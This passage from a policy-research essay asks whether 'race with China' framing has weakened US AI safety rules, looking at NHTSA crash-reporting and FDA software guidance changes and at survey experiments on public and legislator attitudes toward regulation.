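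If race framing had determined the details, we would expect most of the relief to go to the companies building driverless cars. Waymo and its competitors did get the $1,000 threshold, but they must still report every tow-away, while companies selling driver assistance don't have to. A separate change in the framework, to an exemption program, fits Duffy's argument best. The program had let companies operate imported automated vehicles that didn't meet all federal standards, and the department opened it to American-built ones. Ending a rule that favored imports is a plausible response to foreign competition.

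In an official notice in May 2026, NHTSA used the patchwork argument to support a safety duty, citing the framework's aim of replacing "an onerous patchwork of State laws" as a reason to keep comprehensive federal crash reporting. Weakening the federal duty could lead to more state rules. NHTSA had stopped collecting reports of Level 2 tow-aways, and a bill in the California Legislature proposed making manufacturers report them to the state within five days.

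### Clinical software and wellness devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, so its maker has duties before and after it goes on sale. Congress exempted software that advises doctors and other health professionals if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

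On January 6, 2026, the agency issued two new guidance documents, one on these clinical decision tools and one on low-risk wellness products. FDA commissioner Martin Makary said in a video that the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Neither document specifically mentions AI. At the CES technology show, Makary called the agency's direction "deregulatory" and said it would eliminate at least half of its digital health guidance (The Compliance Signal, *FDA Overhauls Digital Health Oversight*, 2026). These remarks are competitiveness language but, unlike Duffy's, name no rival.

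Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the FDA added conditions that weren't in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The clearest example was the requirement that a tool give doctors more than one option to escape regulation, which is described in Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Under the new version, a tool that gives a single recommendation still counts as a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

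There is a good case for this change. Suppose a patient is allergic to every suitable antibiotic except one. Under the old guidance, the software's maker had to either list an antibiotic the patient shouldn't take or accept regulation as a device, and the longer list would hardly make the patient safer. But the FDA didn't define "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A company could decide too readily that only one treatment qualifies, and a busy doctor who sees one answer may not look for another.

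The changes to wellness products affect consumers more directly. The National Law Review reports that the FDA now says it won't focus its oversight on wellness products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen levels if they meet its criteria. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The underlying law still applies, but companies may be less sure what evidence they need.

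A comparison of statutes would miss this because Congress didn't change the law. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) notes that the new guidance keeps the four statutory conditions, and Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* says that FDA guidance isn't legally binding. Like Britain's growth duty, the guidance affects safety through enforcement. A researcher scoring stringency would have to record whether a duty exists and whether the regulator intends to enforce it.

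The cause is also harder to trace here than in the vehicle case. The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comments, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size, so there is no consultation record of who asked for what. Legal criticism of the 2022 guidance probably explains part of the change. But the agency acted on that criticism only after a new administration had promised to deregulate AI, so party control is again a confounder. Everything in the guidance can be explained without reference to a race with China.

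### Human supervision as a reason for lighter duties

Both agencies relaxed rules for software that a person is supposed to supervise, such as a driver watching a Level 2 car or a doctor checking a clinical recommendation. NHTSA kept stricter reporting for automated driving systems and told the Associated Press that "stronger safety protocols are needed" when no driver is present. Human supervision explains which products got relief better than competition with China does, though it doesn't explain the relief for wellness products, which people often use without a doctor.

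Professional norms help explain why regulators accept lighter rules in medicine. A doctor has training and a duty to the patient, so the FDA can leave part of the checking to the doctor. The driver of a Level 2 car has much less training and may stop paying attention because the car usually drives without trouble. If human supervision is the reason for lighter rules, the regulator needs evidence that the supervision works, and for cars, crash reports are one of the main sources. NHTSA accepts much of this argument. When a commenter asked it to stop collecting Level 2 reports altogether, it refused because the reports had informed numerous investigations.

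### Why some vehicle duties held or grew

In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was working on new safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), officials want to define the skills these vehicles must have, create tests to measure them, and finish before Trump's term ends. The Office of Management and Budget lists the plan in its regulatory agenda, which says the tests should be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA also plans to write its crash-reporting order into permanent regulations. Otherwise the order, issued in April 2025, will expire after three years. These are only plans, but the lost ground hypothesis doesn't predict them from a department that says it is racing China.

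Visible accidents are the most likely reason. Waymo had recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its vehicles had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A week before describing the new requirements, Morrison told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Voters can easily understand the problem when a car blocks an ambulance, and no one needs statistical analysis to detect it, whereas a biased hiring program or a wrong clinical recommendation can do harm for years before anyone notices a pattern.

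The existing statute helped duties survive because it gives NHTSA a safety mandate and the power to demand reports, with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The agency needed no new law to keep the program. But the statute was the same in April 2025, when the agency was cutting duties, so it can't explain why officials later wanted new ones.

Insurers had less visible influence. IIHS supported continued reporting and asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage too, so that researchers could calculate crash rates. The agency declined, saying the program exists to find defects and mileage reports would add to the burden. IIHS also suggested bringing the reporting criteria closer to what people report to the police, which would cut the number of reports substantially, so support from insurers doesn't always mean support for more duties.

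Companies also stand to gain from the planned tests. Morrison said a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The agency is removing requirements written for human drivers, and in June it proposed dropping the mandate for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla sell its Cybercab. Morrison said such vehicles would still have to meet the same performance requirements, but braking tests don't show whether a vehicle's software recognizes a school bus. As the agency lets companies remove more human controls, tests of the software that replaces the driver become more necessary.

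## Whether race framing changes what people and officials want

Part of the lost ground hypothesis is that race framing makes voters or officials less willing to support safety duties, which an experiment can test. Nobody can randomly assign race framing to state bills, but a pollster can show a paragraph about China to a randomly chosen half of a sample. The two halves should have about the same mix of parties, incomes and earlier opinions, so these are unlikely to explain a difference in their answers. However, the answers are opinions given a minute after reading a paragraph, so they are only indirect evidence of how race framing affects the text of a law.

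### Experiments that change the message

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on the subject in 2019, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone in the survey read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some also read one of three versions of a short news article. In the first, a National Security Council official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

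Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so that it wouldn't fall behind. The second was that it should cooperate with China, perhaps including on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages. Most of the articles made little difference, but the Musk version reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

This is limited evidence against persuasion. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding more race framing, and neither statement was about domestic regulation. More usefully, answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many people evidently saw no conflict between keeping up with China and cooperating with it.

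The closest test of the competitiveness argument against domestic rules concerns antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and some mergers. In *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, Brutger and Pond (2025) surveyed 2,843 Americans in summer 2020. The comparison group read a definition of antitrust and a sentence saying the government often enforces these laws against large American companies. Another group also read that some people say the laws put American companies "at a disadvantage relative to foreign companies". Support for strengthening the laws was 58.7% in the comparison group and 48.5% in the group that also read about the disadvantage.

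A ten-point drop is a large effect for one sentence. If the study's six groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 470 people, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 16.5 points. Brutger and Pond found that the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, between more and less nationalistic people, or between those who had technology companies in mind and those who didn't. Few respondents mentioned China when asked what they had been thinking about, so the argument can apparently work without a named rival.

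The effect would probably be smaller for AI safety rules. It is easier to believe that American firms lose ground to foreign ones because of antitrust law, which can directly limit a company's size, than because of a duty to report accidents. Respondents also heard no reply to the argument, whereas voters in a real dispute usually hear both sides. The researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance, which leaves more room for a chance result, though they reported several findings that went against their expectations. The experiment also can't distinguish the lost ground hypothesis from the real competition one, because a person who learns that a law harms American companies may have good reason to like it less.

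In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason. But people who are willing to share their data can still want a strict privacy law. Sanctions are also a hostile act by a foreign government, so they may provoke a stronger reaction than talk of a race.

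In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a pre-registered experiment with 2,142 people in the United States. Positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulating AI, so worrying messages about China might have the same effect.

No well-known experiment has randomly assigned people to read a passage about the race with China and then measured their support for AI safety rules. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. They could ask separately about weapons tests, incident reports and discrimination audits. Under the changed coverage hypothesis, the passage would raise support for the weapons tests and lower it for the audits, which researchers would miss if they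 asked only one question about "regulation".

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Without a race frame, people tend to prefer safety. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

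People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety (roughly 56% against 44%). This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the preference in China was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the content of the rules but never told a random group that the country was losing to a rival, so they didn't test race framing. An American who generally prefers safety to innovation might choose differently if the innovation option promised to keep the country ahead of China. Adding that promise to some proposals at random would test the frame.

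Left-right ideology made no clear difference to which kind of rule respondents preferred, but Republican legislators have been less likely than Democratic ones to vote for consumer protection bills on AI. Party conflict over these bills may therefore come more from politicians than from the public. Highly educated respondents with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. Legislators and their advisers often come from this group, so they may respond to race framing differently from the average voter.

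### Importance questions and forced choices

Poll results on American opinion differ depending on whether pollsters ask people to give anything up. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) report how important people think it is for the United States to lead. Three other polls made respondents choose between priorities: a Change Research poll described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a Napolitan News Service poll (2026), and a poll in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026).

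| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| Change Research in Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China? | Majority for stricter rules |
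| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Which is riskier, limited regulation or strict rules that might let China lead? | 43% limited regulation; 33% strict rules; 23% not sure |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 people | Help for workers who lose jobs to AI, or incentives to outcompete the world? | 58% help; 20% incentives; 22% not sure |

RAND's survey question doesn't fully support its conclusion that the public agrees with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority, because respondents could call leadership important without ranking it above anything else. The share who call it important also depends on which answers are counted. Counting only scores of 8 or more lowers RAND's figure from 72% to about 56%, and excluding "somewhat important" lowers Pew's from 77% to 43%.

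People can support both America's lead in AI and stricter rules. In a March 2025 poll of 2,299 registered voters, Change Research found majorities for maintaining the lead and for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. If, for example, 72% of people considered the lead important and 60% chose strict rules over it, at least 32% would hold both views. A politician could accurately quote either figure alone and still give the wrong impression of what those people want.

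Forced-choice questions assume that rules and leadership conflict, which is much of what the two sides dispute. A voter who thinks that good safety rules would help American companies has no suitable answer. Wording can also bias the answers. The Blue Rose Research option about outcompeting the world added that technology companies would profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Someone who rejected it may care a lot about China and even more about jobs, and the alternative was help for workers, not safety testing. Swartz gives neither the exact wording nor the percentages for the choice about China, so that result is hard to compare with the Napolitan one, where strict regulation won only a plurality.

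More basically, everyone in these polls heard about the foreign rival, so the results can't show whether hearing about it changed their answers. Suppose 70% of voters would support strict rules if the question didn't mention China, and 55% support them when it does. Race framing would have reduced support by 15 points, but the headline would still be that voters reject the race argument. A pollster could check this cheaply by leaving China out of the question for a random half of the sample.

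Party differences are also less clear-cut than the political debate suggests. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important. But Change Research found that more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them, even at the risk of losing the lead. In the Napolitan poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought limited regulation was the bigger risk. That six-point gap could easily be due to chance, with perhaps 350 voters from each party, but the result gives no sign that Republican voters are especially receptive to the argument about China.

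Many people may already have absorbed that argument. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although recent technical estimates mostly put Chinese models some months behind. If people already believe their country is losing, another message about the race will probably have little effect in an experiment. That small effect wouldn't rule out a larger one from years of earlier messages.

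Groups with an interest in the result sometimes commission or cite the polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants stronger copyright protection. Guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The article gives no percentages or sample size, and comparing the popularity of different ideas doesn't show what people would choose if they had to give one up. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which three in four voters were skeptical of the argument for racing. These results agree with the Change Research polls but add little independent evidence.

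### Local officials and state legislators

Local officials became much more supportive of regulation after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

| Officials who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
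| All | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

Across both years, 62% of the officials expected AI to be good for American innovation, 72% wanted regulation to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% supported auditing hiring systems for bias. The rise among Republicans is much larger than the ten-point effect in the antitrust experiment, which suggests that events can matter more than wording. But Hatz and colleagues didn't vary the framing. Their second survey also came two years before the campaign for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Republican officials may have changed their minds again since then.

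For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators, who write the bills in question, to take a survey in December 2021. They received answers from 129 offices, about 2%. Of these, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. The parties disagreed more about methods. Formal government regulation was supported by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and Republicans gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

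A survey of 129 offices is too small to test framing effects well. If researchers split the offices into two groups, they could reliably detect only an effect of about 24 percentage points or more. The legislators who answer a survey on AI may also be unusually interested in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators argued over particular bills. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and one called the bill a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead, the legislature dropped the proof requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. Legislators reframed and weakened the bill without mentioning China. The case can't show that the new argument won the votes, because the bill had changed too. Some legislators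 had also questioned whether anyone could prove that software was free of bias.

A larger experiment, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), tested whether race framing gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. They randomly varied whether a message told a story, offered expert information or only introduced the organization. Some messages concerned economic and geopolitical matters, such as competition between the United States and China, while others concerned ethics, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

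*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports a pre-registered experiment on messages to legislators' offices. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with a basic introduction, and expert information did about as well. Economic and geopolitical messages attracted no more interest than ethical ones, in either party. This is good evidence on attention because the study was pre-registered and the researchers recorded what the offices did. But clicking on a message doesn't show support for it, since a legislator might open one about China to argue against it. The experiment also tested economic and geopolitical arguments together, and it predates most of the current bills.

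### Effects that voter surveys would miss

Race framing could weaken a law even if it hardly changes voters' views. Most voters never hear about an amendment that removes an audit, and few choose a candidate because of it. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. A legislator can ignore the majority on such an issue with little risk of losing votes, so polls showing support for strict rules don't prove that legislators will keep those rules when they hear the race argument.

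Officials may also respond differently from voters. A legislator on a technology committee hears about China from lobbyists, federal officials and colleagues over many months, and a single paragraph in a survey can't reproduce that. In Hatz and colleagues' survey, 52% of local officials didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Such officials may rely more on whoever explains the subject to them, whether that is a company or a safety campaigner. RAND found that people more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important. If that is also true of the legislative staff who draft bills, they may take the race more seriously than voters do.

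The framing could also affect which bills reach a vote. A committee chair who hears mostly about China may schedule a hearing on data centers and never get to a bill on hiring software. The email experiment is weak evidence against this, since the China messages drew no extra attention. But it measured interest in a webinar, not how legislators choose among bills when time is short.

Race framing might also influence policy through donors. If it persuaded forty wealthy people to fund a campaign against a bill, the effect could be large, and a survey of 2,000 voters would almost certainly miss it. But the donors might have paid for the campaign anyway, as the decoration hypothesis suggests. Public polls can't distinguish these possibilities. Interviews with donors might, though donors have reasons to give a patriotic explanation for a financial decision.

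A follow-up to the email experiment could test the effect on officials more directly. Researchers could send some legislators a briefing on competition with China and others an equally long briefing that doesn't mention it, then compare their votes on audits and reporting duties. Because legislators discuss what they read with colleagues, assigning whole legislatures to one briefing or the other would be safer. That would leave at most fifty states to compare, and only those that voted on a similar bill would provide any evidence.
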